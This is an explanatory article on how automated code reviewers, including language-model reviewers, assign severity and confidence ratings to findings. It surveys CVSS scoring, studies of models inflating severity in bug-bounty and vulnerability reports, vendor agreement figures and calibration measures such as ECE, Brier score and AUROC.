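# Severity and confidence ratings in automated review, and their effect on trust and decisions

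## What do severity and confidence ratings on an automated review mean?

In an automated review, a program checks somebody's work and reports the problems it detects so that a person can deal with them. Such programs exist for written work too, but the practice is most developed in software. A programmer who wants to change a shared code base opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a set of edits, and colleagues read it before the edits are merged. An automated reviewer comments on the same page, usually next to the relevant line. Each problem it reports is called a finding. Many automated reviewers give each finding a severity rating, which is a label or score for how much harm the problem would do if it is real. Some also give it a confidence rating, which is a label or score for how likely the problem is to be real.

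Older automated reviewers are static analysers, which compare code with rules written by people, without running the code. One rule might match any database query that includes unchecked user input. Newer reviewers use a language model, which reads the edited lines, often with the surrounding code, and writes comments in prose. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for these newer reviewers, defines a review as a set of pairs, each containing a written recommendation and a code change that would resolve the problem. Some teams combine the two kinds of reviewer. OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026) describes a workflow in which model agents investigate the code behind each finding from the rule-based scanners Semgrep and Bandit.

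A sample comment in *Governance & Control for Agentic Development*, the home page of CodeRabbit, which sells a language-model reviewer, shows the usual form. The comment is labeled "Potential issue | Major" and advises rejecting expired refresh tokens (credentials that keep a user signed in) before issuing a session, with a one-line fix that checks the expiry time. "Major" is the severity rating. "Potential issue" is a category that, according to CodeRabbit's *Overview*, covers bugs, vulnerabilities and problematic code patterns, as opposed to refactoring suggestions and nitpicks. The comment has no confidence rating, although "potential" could be mistaken for one.

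### Harm and likelihood

Suppose a reviewer reports two problems in one pull request. The first is a misspelled word in an error message. It has low severity because it hardly matters, and high confidence because anyone can see it. The second is that a certain sequence of requests might let a visitor skip the login check. This has critical severity because, if it is real, a stranger can enter any account. But it has low confidence because it is probably a false alarm. The reviewer had no access to the code that handles those requests earlier on, and that code may well block the sequence.

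Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, an October 2026 study of how well coding agents find bugs across whole repositories, told every agent to treat severity and confidence as "independent axes" and not to let one bleed into the other. (A coding agent is a language model that can read files and run commands by itself.)

Many tools instead print a single "priority", and a natural way to calculate it is to multiply the two ratings into an expected harm. Suppose the typo does 1 unit of harm and is 90% likely to be real, while the bypass would do 90 units and is 1% likely. Both have an expected harm of 0.9, so they get the same priority. But the author can correct the typo in seconds, while someone has to trace the request through the earlier code to find out whether the bypass finding is worthless or the most urgent item on the page. The merged label hides which finding needs fixing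 and which needs investigating. A programmer who disagrees with the label also can't tell whether the dispute is about the harm or the evidence.

Severity labels can also reflect ease of attack and team policy. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sets severity for its code reviewer using a table of impact and ease of attack. A flaw that can crash the system rates Medium if an attacker can reach it over the internet and Low if the attacker needs access to the system. The table accounts for the likelihood that someone exploits a real flaw, but not for the chance that the reviewer made the flaw up. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the best-known scheme for rating security flaws, uses defined metrics to produce a severity score from 0 to 10. Team policy can also set the label. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* includes an example of a custom instruction to treat typos in documentation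 as P1, the second-highest priority. A P1 label on a typo then reflects what the team wants fixed and provides very little information about harm.

### Where a rating comes from

The simplest method is to fix the rating in advance. Whoever writes a static-analysis rule gives it a severity, and every match gets that severity. GitHub rates its code quality findings this way, labeling each one Error, Warning or Note according to the rule it matched. This makes the ratings consistent and easy to audit. But the rule's author cannot know where matches will turn up, so an unchecked input gets the same label in a payment service as in a throwaway script.

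Developers can have a language model write a rating as part of each finding. A confidence rating written this way is a stated confidence. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, a guide for teams that want to run their own reviewer, includes an output template that requires a confidence score between 0 and 1 and a priority between 0 and 3 for every finding. The accompanying prompt doesn't explain what a 0.7 or a priority of 2 means, and it mentions confidence only in connection with the overall verdict on the pull request, so the ratings of individual findings depend on whatever the model learned about such numbers in training.

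Confidence can also come from token probabilities. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token it could produce next. A developer can present a finding to the model, ask whether it is real, and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly:

score = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

If p(yes) is 0.60 and p(no) is 0.20, the score is 0.75. This is finer-grained than a written "High", but it is still a probability about the next word. Only a calibration test can show whether three quarters of findings with that score are right. The method also needs access to the probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

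A fourth method is to run the reviewer several times and count how often the same finding comes back. Paina and colleagues compared agents' findings with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 repositories fixed over 18 months. They ran one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ten times. On average, only 57% of one run's findings also appeared in a second run. Of the findings that appeared in all ten, 10.5% matched a bug that the maintainers fixed, against 7.0% for a single run. Repetition therefore helps predict whether a finding will match a fixed bug, but not by much. It seems to partly measure how easily language models in general can find a bug. Other models found one of the maintainers' bugs 87% of the time when nine out of nine Luna runs had found it, and 5% of the time when none of the nine had. An error that the model makes every time will also score as high agreement.

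In the last method, a second model checks the finding. Paina and colleagues built a panel for this. Two models independently judged each finding and were told to write a proof of concept that triggers the bug. If they disagreed, two more models judged it, and if those also disagreed, the result counted as inconclusive. The checks cost $0.86 per finding. One of the researchers graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts. The researcher and the panel agreed on 93% of the 131 findings that both had decided. This is decent support for the panel, but it excludes the hard cases that one or both left undecided.

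*Code Review*, the documentation for Anthropic's pull request reviewer, describes a verification step that checks candidate findings against how the code behaves and removes suspected false positives before any findings are shown. The confidence judgement is used to decide which findings to show, so developers see a severity label on each one but no confidence rating.

### What current products show

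Severity labels are now common, but makers define them quite differently. CodeRabbit defines its five levels by harm: Critical means system failures, security breaches or data loss, and Info needs no action. SonarSource, which makes a rule-based analyser, also uses five levels of impact. Qodo's *Configure Severity Levels and Inline Comment Thresholds in PRs* names the levels after the response it expects, with "Action Required" at the top. Anthropic's "Important" likewise means that the author should fix the bug before merging, and its "Nit" marks something minor that should not hold up the merge. Its third label, "Pre-existing", marks a bug that was already in the code base, which could be trivial or disastrous. GitHub (2026) added High, Medium and Low labels to Copilot code review in May 2026, but its announcement does not define them.

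Greptile's *AI Code Reviews* defines three priorities by type of problem. P0 covers security exploits, data loss and severe crashes, P1 covers incorrect behaviour, and P2 covers style, naming and missing tests. Of 17 million issues that Greptile flagged from March 2026 on, 1% were P0, 52% P1 and 47% P2. The label doesn't help a developer with ten P1 findings decide which to read first.

Greptile also prints a "confidence score" from 1 to 5, which is easy to misread because it rates how safe the whole pull request is to merge, not how sure the reviewer is of a finding. If the reviewer finds a bug that will certainly destroy customer data, its confidence in that finding should be close to 100%, but the pull request should score near the bottom of Greptile's scale. Under OpenAI's guide, the model also rates the whole pull request, but it gives a verdict ("patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect")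 and a separate confidence in that verdict. The same change could get "incorrect" with a confidence of 0.95 under OpenAI's scheme and a 1 out of 5 under Greptile's.

| Reviewer | Severity or priority labels | Confidence rating | Definitions of the levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot code review | High, Medium, Low | None described | Names only |
| Anthropic Code Review | Important, Nit, Pre-existing | None | By whether to fix before merging, and by origin |
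| CodeRabbit | Critical, Major, Minor, Trivial, Info | None | By harm |
| Qodo | Action Required, Remediation Recommended, Other | None described | By response needed |
| Greptile | P0, P1, P2 | 1 to 5, for the whole pull request | By type of problem; score by readiness to merge |
| OpenAI Codex guide | Priority 0 to 3 | 0 to 1, for each finding and for the verdict | None in the prompt |

Only the Codex guide includes a confidence rating for each finding. The GitHub version shows confidence and priority under every comment, while the GitLab version shows confidence without priority. Anthropic's command for reviewing code locally lets the user pick an effort level instead. The two lowest levels report only the findings with the highest confidence, and higher levels also include less certain ones. The user therefore sets a rough confidence cut-off but sees no rating on individual findings.

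### A written rubric for confidence

Paina and colleagues do define their levels, based on what the agent has checked. High confidence requires that "you can name the concrete inputs or caller that triggers the bug", and that the agent has looked for the obvious things that might prevent the bug. Medium is for a plausible bug where "at least one step rests on an assumption you couldn't verify". Low applies when the code "pattern-matches a known bug class, or something smells off", and the agent cannot rule out a safeguard elsewhere. The login bypass above would be Low or Medium, depending on how far the reviewer traced the requests.

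The rubric also warns, "If most of your findings are marked High, you are almost certainly over-confident", because the agent has not executed the code and has seen only part of the code base. An agent about to default to High confidence should choose Medium instead. Similarly, an agent unsure between two adjacent severity levels should choose the lower one, because a later checker has trouble spotting an inflated severity without rereading the code from scratch. Both instructions lower ratings, so the researchers evidently expected agents to rate findings too high. The confidence levels have no percentages attached, so a developer who reads "High" learns what kind of evidence to expect but not how likely the finding is to be correct.

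### Precision, trust and reliance

A confidence rating applies to one finding, while precision is the share of findings in a batch that are real. Precision can change enormously depending on what counts as real. In PROBE, no model's precision exceeded 8.1% when only bugs that maintainers later fixed counted as correct, yet human and model judges considered 85% of the findings valid. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect. That is the company's own figure, and it doesn't include wrong findings that engineers ignored without marking them.

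Pereira and colleagues handle the problem by sorting comments into bug hits (the comment identifies the known defect), valid suggestions (sound advice about something else) and noise. From these they compute

precision = bug hits / all comments

usefulness rate = (bug hits + valid suggestions) / all comments

signal-to-noise ratio = (bug hits + valid suggestions) / noise

If a reviewer posts 100 comments, of which 20 are hits, 50 are valid suggestions and 30 are noise, its precision is 20%, its usefulness rate is 70% and its signal-to-noise ratio is about 2.3. This definition of precision is stricter than the ordinary one because it counts only hits, and some of the 50 suggestions may point to real problems that the benchmark doesn't list.

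Pereira and colleagues call the signal-to-noise ratio a primary proxy for developer trust. The ratio is based only on the comments, not on anything developers say or do, though it is reasonable to guess that noise reduces trust. Trust is what a person believes about a system's reliability, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is whether the person acts on the system's output, and researchers measure it by observing behaviour. Overreliance is acting on the output when it is wrong.

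Trust and reliance can differ because people don't act on belief alone. A developer who thinks poorly of a reviewer may still accept its suggested fix because accepting takes one click and arguing would take longer. Another may trust the reviewer completely but skip a correct finding because the release is due in an hour. A severity label can widen this gap, since a comment marked "Critical" is harder to ignore even for someone who doubts it. Greptile reports that 61% of its comments led to a code change in the third quarter of 2026. This figure measures reliance, but not how many of those developers believed the comment or how many of the changes responded to a wrong finding. To count overreliance, a researcher has to know independently which findings were false, and few product statistics include that.

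## How accurate are the severity ratings that models give?

A tester can often confirm that a bug is real by triggering it, but no test directly measures how serious it is. Researchers therefore compare a model's severity rating with one from a person or organisation they trust. In security, both ratings usually use CVSS. Most of the available evidence points to severity inflation, where a model systematically rates findings as more serious than qualified assessors do.

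### How CVSS turns metrics into a score

FIRST, an association of security response teams, maintains CVSS, which breaks the question of how severe a flaw is into smaller questions called metrics. In version 3.1, an assessor answers eight of them to get a base score, which does not account for where the software is installed.

Take a web application in which any logged-in user can see and edit a few minor fields in other users' profiles, such as their time zone. An assessor would rate it like this:

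| Metric | Question | Answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | From where can an attacker reach the flaw? | Network (N) | 0.85 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Does the attack depend on conditions the attacker can't control? | Low (L) | 0.77 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access does the attacker need beforehand? | Low (L) | 0.62 |
| User Interaction (UI) | Does another person have to do something, such as click a link? | None (N) | 0.85 |
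| Scope (S) | Does the damage reach parts under a different security authority? | Unchanged (U) | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much information leaks? | Low (L) | 0.22 |
| Integrity (I) | How much can the attacker alter? | Low (L) | 0.22 |
| Availability (A) | How much of the service goes down? | None (N) | 0 |

Assessors write the answers as a string called a vector, here AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:U/C:L/I:L/A:N. The US standards institute NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a public catalogue that gives CVSS scores for known flaws. With the formula in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, the calculation goes:

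impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0)] = 2.514

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835

score = 2.514 + 2.835 = 5.349, rounded up to 5.4

Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High and 9.0 to 10.0 Critical, so this flaw is Medium.

The assessor might instead reason that someone who can edit a profile could find a way to take over the account, and answer High for confidentiality and integrity. Each of those weights then becomes 0.56, the impact rises to 5.177 and the score becomes 8.1, which is High. If the assessor also misreads Scope as Changed, the formula uses a steeper impact curve and multiplies the total by 1.08. With three of the eight answers wrong, a minor privacy bug scores 9.6, which is Critical, and moves to the top of the queue.

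### Eight models on 240 bug reports

Bug bounty programs pay outside researchers to report security flaws, and the vendor needs a severity rating for each report to decide what to fix first. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested whether language models could supply that rating. It used 240 public reports from the bounty platform Huntr, each with a complete CVSS vector that the vendor and the researcher had agreed on. Eight models scored the reports under up to four kinds of prompt, which varied in whether they included reasoning steps and a worked example.

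The best combinations put 49.58% of reports in the correct band. Always answering "Medium" would have scored 39.17%, since 94 of the 240 reports were Medium. A much older technique that predicts the score from word frequencies reached 42.92%. At this sample size, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the best language models were only just ahead of the word-frequency technique. Two of the smaller models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, did not beat "always Medium" under any prompt.

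Many of the errors were large. The most accurate configuration (one model with one prompt) was off by 1.58 points on average. In every configuration, at least 14.6% of predictions missed by more than three points. In the worst configuration, 41.6% missed by two or more bands.

Every configuration overrated at least 45.4% of the reports, and one overrated 91.0%. The lower figure should be read with care because it counts any score above the agreed one, even by 0.1. One configuration underrated 47.9% of reports, so it can't have overrated more than 52.1% and had little or no bias toward high ratings. Feng and colleagues found overrating much more common than underrating overall, but the tendency to overrate clearly varied with the model and the prompt.

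When the prompt included a worked example, none of the eight models correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low reports. None rated more than ten of the 240 reports Low, and seven rated too many High. Low reports make up only a tenth of the benchmark, so a model can miss nearly all of them without losing much accuracy. But a team with a long queue relies on Low ratings to decide what it can postpone.

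Further training on about 4,000 other reports helped somewhat, and a version of Qwen2.5-7B reached 56.25%. This figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the training settings using the same 240 reports.

Some of the errors were in arithmetic. DeepSeek-R1 and LLaMA-3.1-405B each produced a vector whose correct score is 10.0 but reported 9.8. A developer can eliminate these errors by having the model choose the metrics and an ordinary program calculate the score.

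Accuracy on individual metrics can be much higher than accuracy on whole ratings. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier test by Jafarikhah and colleagues in which GPT-5 got about 79% of individual metrics right on short descriptions of known flaws. If errors were independent, a model with that accuracy would get all eight metrics right only about 15% of the time (0.79 to the eighth power). But real errors tend to occur together, and a rating with some wrong metrics can still fall in the right severity band, so accuracy on individual metrics can't be converted into accuracy on whole ratings, or the reverse.

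### Why the ratings run high

Feng and colleagues compared the models' reasoning with the agreed vectors on four reports and found three mistakes, each of which raises the score.

The models treated possible harm as if a vulnerability report had demonstrated it. One report described a flaw that lets an attacker overwrite files, and mentioned that the attacker could use it to plant login keys. The agreed vector had no loss of confidentiality, because the flaw itself discloses nothing. Every model that gave a usable rating chose High for confidentiality. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that overwriting files could let the attacker run code, which could expose data. This could well happen, but CVSS assessors score the impact that the report substantiates.

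The models also confused the size of the damage with a change of Scope, which records only whether the damage crosses from one security authority to another. In an example from the CVSS specification, a flaw in Microsoft Word lets an attacker compromise all of a computer's system files. The Scope is Unchanged because Word and those files fall under the same authority, but all eight models answered Changed.

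When a report lacked details, the models tended to assume the worst and rate it as more severe, often after noting that it was incomplete. Under CVSS, the assessor should treat missing information as unknown and score what the evidence supports.

This last mistake largely explains why Low ratings almost disappeared. An assessor needs only one plausible route to serious harm to justify a High rating, but must conclude that no worse route exists to justify a Low one, and a bug report rarely contains the evidence for that. A report on a file-upload flaw will describe how to upload a file, but may not cover whether the server would ever execute it. Across all configurations, including the fine-tuned models, median accuracy was 28.6% for unrestricted file uploads, compared with 62.5% for access-control flaws. The samples for most types of flaw were small, so the ranking is rough.

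Bounty payments usually rise with severity, which gives researchers a reason to describe everything a flaw could lead to. So part of the inflation probably comes from the reports. But the three causes come from a close reading of four cases, and nobody has counted how often each one occurs across the benchmark.

The models were also old by the time the study appeared. The newest of the eight, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems because accuracy did not rise with capability among the models they tested. The argument may have some merit, but it is based only on models released well before 2026.

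Researchers ran two current models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, on four security reports. Opus 5.5, which could run code and consult the specification, calculated every score correctly. But it inferred too much from one report, about a website that lets users change an account's e-mail address without entering a password. It scored the flaw 6.1 on the reasoning that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed. When the researchers moved the reporter's claims into a separate field that did not count towards the score, the model's score fell to 4.2.

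The model's rating of 6.1 is inflated compared with the NVD's 3.5 for this flaw, but too low compared with the 8.1 label on Huntr, which is the kind of label the benchmark uses. An agreed vector is negotiated with a researcher who may benefit from a high score, so some of the benchmark's labels may be inflated too.

### Anthropic's figures for its own models

Anthropic reports much closer agreement. In April 2026 it gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong security skills, and used the model to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. The model could read the source code, run the program and write an attack to prove a bug was real, so it had far more evidence than a model that sees only a bounty report.

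The launch post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), includes a widely reported comparison with human contractors, who reviewed 198 vulnerability reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89% of the reports and were within one level on 98%. But Anthropic sent only the highest-severity bugs to human reviewers. A set chosen this way would contain few truly Low findings, which the models in the bounty study almost always got wrong.

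Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May, reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated High or Critical. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as High or Critical. The model had therefore overrated 493 real vulnerabilities, and the other 165 findings were not valid.

The gap between 89% and 62.4% is partly due to the May figure counting invalid findings as failures, although the mistake in those is about whether the bug exists rather than how severe it is. Among the valid findings, reviewers confirmed 69% as High or Critical. This is still well below 89%, even though the May test was more lenient in that it still counted a finding as confirmed if it moved from Critical to High.

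Anthropic (2026) also publishes a dashboard of its disclosures. The edition of 2 November compares Claude's first rating with the outside firm's rating for 1,868 findings:

| Claude's rating | Firm: Critical | Firm: High | Firm: Medium | Firm: Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude's severity ratings matched the firms' exactly for 88.0% of findings and were within one band for 97.9%. Always answering "High" would have matched 65% of the time, so Claude's lead over a trivial strategy was about 23 percentage points, compared with 10 for the best models in the bounty study. When Claude and the firms disagreed, Claude's rating was higher in 169 cases and lower in 56. Claude's overrating was concentrated in its Critical ratings. The firms agreed with only 56% of these, compared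 with 96% of its High ratings.

The table also implies that firms confirmed 96% of the findings Claude rated High or Critical, up from 69% of the valid ones in May. The dashboard includes findings from several models, so Claude may have improved, but selection could also explain much of the rise. The table covers only findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, which lists those Anthropic has reported to maintainers or plans to report. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, more than three times as many as the table contains, and Anthropic prioritizes critical and high-severity findings when reporting.

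A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a firm reviews 100 real vulnerabilities that Claude rated High, agrees with the rating on 69 and lowers the other 31 to Medium. Anthropic then reports 60 of the 69 but, because Medium findings can wait, only 4 of the 31. The firm agreed with Claude on 60 of the 64 findings now in the ledger, so agreement rises from 69% to 94% only because of the choice of which findings to report.

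Agreement would also rise if reviewers knew the model's rating. A reviewer who opens a report marked "High" may look for reasons to confirm it, or may leave a borderline rating alone because changing it requires a justification. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that Claude's rating is the one recorded before any outside review, so the reviewing firm cannot have influenced it, but the page doesn't describe any step that hides the rating from the firm. A blind test, in which firms rate a random sample of findings without seeing Claude's rating, would remove this problem and the selection problem.

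Project maintainers give much lower severity ratings than Claude does. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, compared findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them High or Critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The sample is selective because it includes only findings for which a maintainer published a rating. Anthropic attributes the gap to maintainers often applying project-specific severity rules that Claude doesn't have access to. This is plausible, though maintainers may also prefer not to advertise a critical flaw in their own software.

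The ledger gives only the final labels, so it is hard to tell which of these explanations is right. As Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* points out, the ledger omits the CVSS metrics, and the assessors may not have used the same method. With those metrics, an outsider could check whether Claude tends to overstate the impact, misread Scope or assume that an attacker can reach code that is normally unreachable.

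### How the environment changes severity

A CVSS base score is supposed to stay the same wherever the software runs. Separate environmental metrics adjust the score to a particular installation, but someone has to supply their values. Rule-based scanners assign fixed severities and usually skip this step.

Goldberg and Engelberg (2026), in *Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings*, measured how much the adjustment could matter. Both work for Sola Security, whose agent they tested. They used findings from two commercial products that check companies' cloud systems for unsafe settings and vulnerable software. Across 99,073 findings, each of the products' 599 rules gave the same severity to everything it matched.

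The agent re-graded 9,967 findings that the products had rated High in eight live environments. For each finding, it proposed how an attacker might exploit the problem, then searched for facts that would help or prevent the attack. For example, one rule matches any firewall setting that accepts traffic from the whole internet on an administrative port. The agent lowers the finding to Medium if the setting applies only to equipment inside the company's network. It raises the finding to Critical if the setting exposes a machine with a public address and a critically vulnerable service, and nothing else blocks the traffic.

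The agent changed 75.1% of the ratings, lowering 58.5% and raising 16.6%. The researchers could check the deciding facts through the cloud provider for 138 rules. For 62 of these rules, the agent raised some findings and lowered others, and for 57 of those 62 it did both within a single environment, so assigning each rule a better fixed severity would not solve the problem. About half of the agent's decisions (49.0%) also depended on something other than the flagged resource, such as a neighbouring machine or data from another security product, so a reviewer that reads only the flagged item could not have had the deciding evidence.

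These results are good evidence that severity varies with the environment, but much weaker evidence that the agent's new ratings are correct. Goldberg and Engelberg checked the facts that decided the ratings against the live systems and confirmed 99.4% of those they could settle, or 81.8% if every unchecked fact counts as wrong. They did not check the ratings themselves. An agent can correctly observe that a service is switched off and still be wrong to lower the rating, because somebody may switch it back on. Help Net Security's *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded* notes that the researchers had no incident data, so nobody knows whether attackers were more likely to exploit the findings whose ratings went up.

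The agent's rules also favoured downgrades. The agent could lower a rating after observing one property that offset the risk, but to raise a rating it needed proof of greater danger and a check for anything that might block the attack. Every finding also started at High, which had only one level above it and several below. The ratio of downgrades to upgrades therefore partly reflects the design of the test.

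### How far human assessors agree

All of these comparisons treat somebody's rating as the correct one, yet people often disagree about severity. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users, who rated common types of vulnerability. Participants rated the Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope metrics inconsistently. Properties of CVSS, such as hard-to-interpret metrics, explained the errors better than an assessor's experience did. About 30% of participants had never read the CVSS documentation.

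Wunder and colleagues asked people to rate the severity of four vulnerabilities each. Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them changed at least one rating. If changes were independent and equally likely for each vulnerability, about a quarter of the individual ratings would have changed. Even at that rate, human ratings are an unreliable standard for judging a model's.

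Wunder and colleagues also describe an earlier survey by Holm and Afridi, in which 384 participants scored vulnerabilities from the NVD. Their severity ratings differed from the NVD's in 38% of cases. That survey used version 2 of CVSS, for which the NVD has only three severity bands, and agreement is easier with fewer bands. Tests of language models show the same pattern. Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 studies in *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* and found that reported accuracy was highest where there were fewest possible labels. Accuracy also changed from one evaluation period to another.

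The bounty study has the same problem with its reference ratings. For two of the four reports that Feng and colleagues examined with current models, the Huntr and NVD labels fall in different severity bands. Four reports are far too few to estimate how often the sources disagree, but they show that a model could match one respected source perfectly and still look inaccurate against another. The best models' 49.58% may therefore be closer to human performance than it appears. Human disagreement alone would not explain why these models missed almost every Low report, since random differences between assessors should produce errors in both directions.

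In Anthropic's figures, the firms matched Claude's exact rating 88% of the time. People matched the NVD less often in the earlier survey, even though they had fewer bands to choose from. Claude's reports included working demonstrations of the bugs, which should make them easier to rate consistently. But we would also expect agreement this high if the reviewers started from Claude's rating and changed it only when they had a strong reason.

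## Does a model's stated confidence match how often its findings are right?

Researchers can check a confidence rating against the facts, which they can't do with a severity rating. If a reviewer marks 100 findings as 80% likely to be real, about 80 of them should be real. In most tests, models state more confidence than their accuracy justifies, by almost 60 percentage points in the worst case. But these tests use exam questions, student answers and research papers, and none measures whether a code reviewer's stated confidence matches how often its findings are right.

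### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Suppose a reviewer reports ten findings with 90% confidence in each, and six are real. Its accuracy is 60%, which is 30 points below its confidence, so it is badly calibrated.

Most reviewers give different ratings to different findings. Researchers then sort the findings into bins by stated confidence (80% to 90%, 90% to 100% and so on) and measure the gap in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by how many findings each bin holds:

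ECE = sum over bins of (findings in bin / all findings) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

An ECE of 0 is perfect. All ten findings above fall in one bin, so the ECE is 0.30. Because ECE ignores the direction of the error, researchers often also report mean confidence minus accuracy, which is positive when the model is overconfident.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome:

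Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated confidence as a fraction, and y is 1 if the finding is real and 0 if it is false. A lower score is better. With p = 0.9, each of the six real findings adds 0.01 and each of the four false ones adds 0.81. The total over the ten findings is 3.30, so the Brier score, which is the average, is 0.33. If the reviewer had stated 60% every time, each real finding would have added 0.16 and each false one 0.36, for a score of 0.24.

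No other single figure would have done better than 60%. When a share q of the findings is real and the reviewer states p for all of them, the score works out as

Brier score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for miscalibration, which is 0.09 for a reviewer that states 90% and zero for one that states 60%. The second term is 0.24 in both cases because each reviewer gives the real and false findings the same rating. To score below 0.24, a reviewer has to rate the real findings higher than the false ones.

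Discrimination is the ability to separate real findings from false ones, and its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real finding has a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

A reviewer can discriminate perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose it states 95% for the six real findings and 90% for the four false ones. Its AUROC is 1, and a team that discarded everything below 92% would keep exactly the real findings. But its mean confidence is 93% against an accuracy of 60%, its Brier score still rounds to 0.33, and anyone who took the 90% ratings literally would believe four false findings. Conversely, a reviewer that states 60% for all ten findings is perfectly calibrated,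 but its ratings don't help anyone decide which findings to read first.

The same example shows that ECE depends on how ratings are binned. It is 0.33 if 90% and 95% share a bin, but 0.39 if each rating gets its own. Small differences in ECE between studies therefore mean little unless the studies use the same bins.

### Tests on exam-style questions

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence across commercial models using 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, each with four options. A quarter were puzzles about physical objects, a quarter were calculations, a quarter asked for exact words from well-known books, and the rest were "unknowable", such as what colour a certain kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (counting three effort settings of GPT-5 separately) answered every question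 three times, each time with a letter and a probability from 0 to 100.

A program that picked answers at random and always stated 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. Five of the fifteen models did worse than the random program, though several of them were reasonably accurate, because the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Almost all its confidence ratings were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%.

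The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration, so a good score can come from either. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had stated 83% for every answer, it would have scored about 0.143, so its score of 0.103 means it also gave lower confidence ratings to its wrong answers. But wrong answers were probably easier to identify with these questions than they would be in a review. The wording of a question about the colour of a kiosk can show that the model lacks the information to answer it, whereas a false bug report usually looks much like a real one.

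The best models did about as well as one human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and one minute per question. A single volunteer's score is very weak evidence about people in general. Not every model was overconfident. Claude Opus 4.6 stated less confidence than its accuracy justified in all four categories.

Whether a model is over- or underconfident depends heavily on how hard the task is. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions. Overall, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where their accuracy was 58.6%. Nearly all of them were underconfident on easier science trivia and reading comprehension questions.

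These sets also differ in subject, so the researchers built another one, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the true probability from US life tables. A guess about an 80-year-old man is very likely to be within 20 years of the truth, while a guess about a newborn is very unlikely to be within one year.

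| Margin allowed | Mean stated confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (hardest) | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years (easiest) | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The models lowered their confidence when the task got harder, but not by nearly enough. Michael and colleagues point out that people make the same error, and that both have the same simple statistical explanation. If confidence is only a rough signal of accuracy, it changes less than accuracy does, so it is too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones.

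The averages in the table combine two different groups. Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Across all of LifeEval, their average stated confidence was 53.5%, and their average score was 54.2%. For the other six, ordinary chat models, the figures were 66.5% and 52.8%. In the most extreme case, Claude Haiku 3, stated confidence hardly changed with difficulty. All 11 models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the sizes of these gaps aren't a reliable guide to current reviewers.

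In another of the six sets, the models read ready-made answers to questions and stated how likely each answer was to be correct. This resembles having a second model check a reviewer's findings. About 52% of the answers were correct, but the models' average confidence was higher, so they rated false answers too highly.

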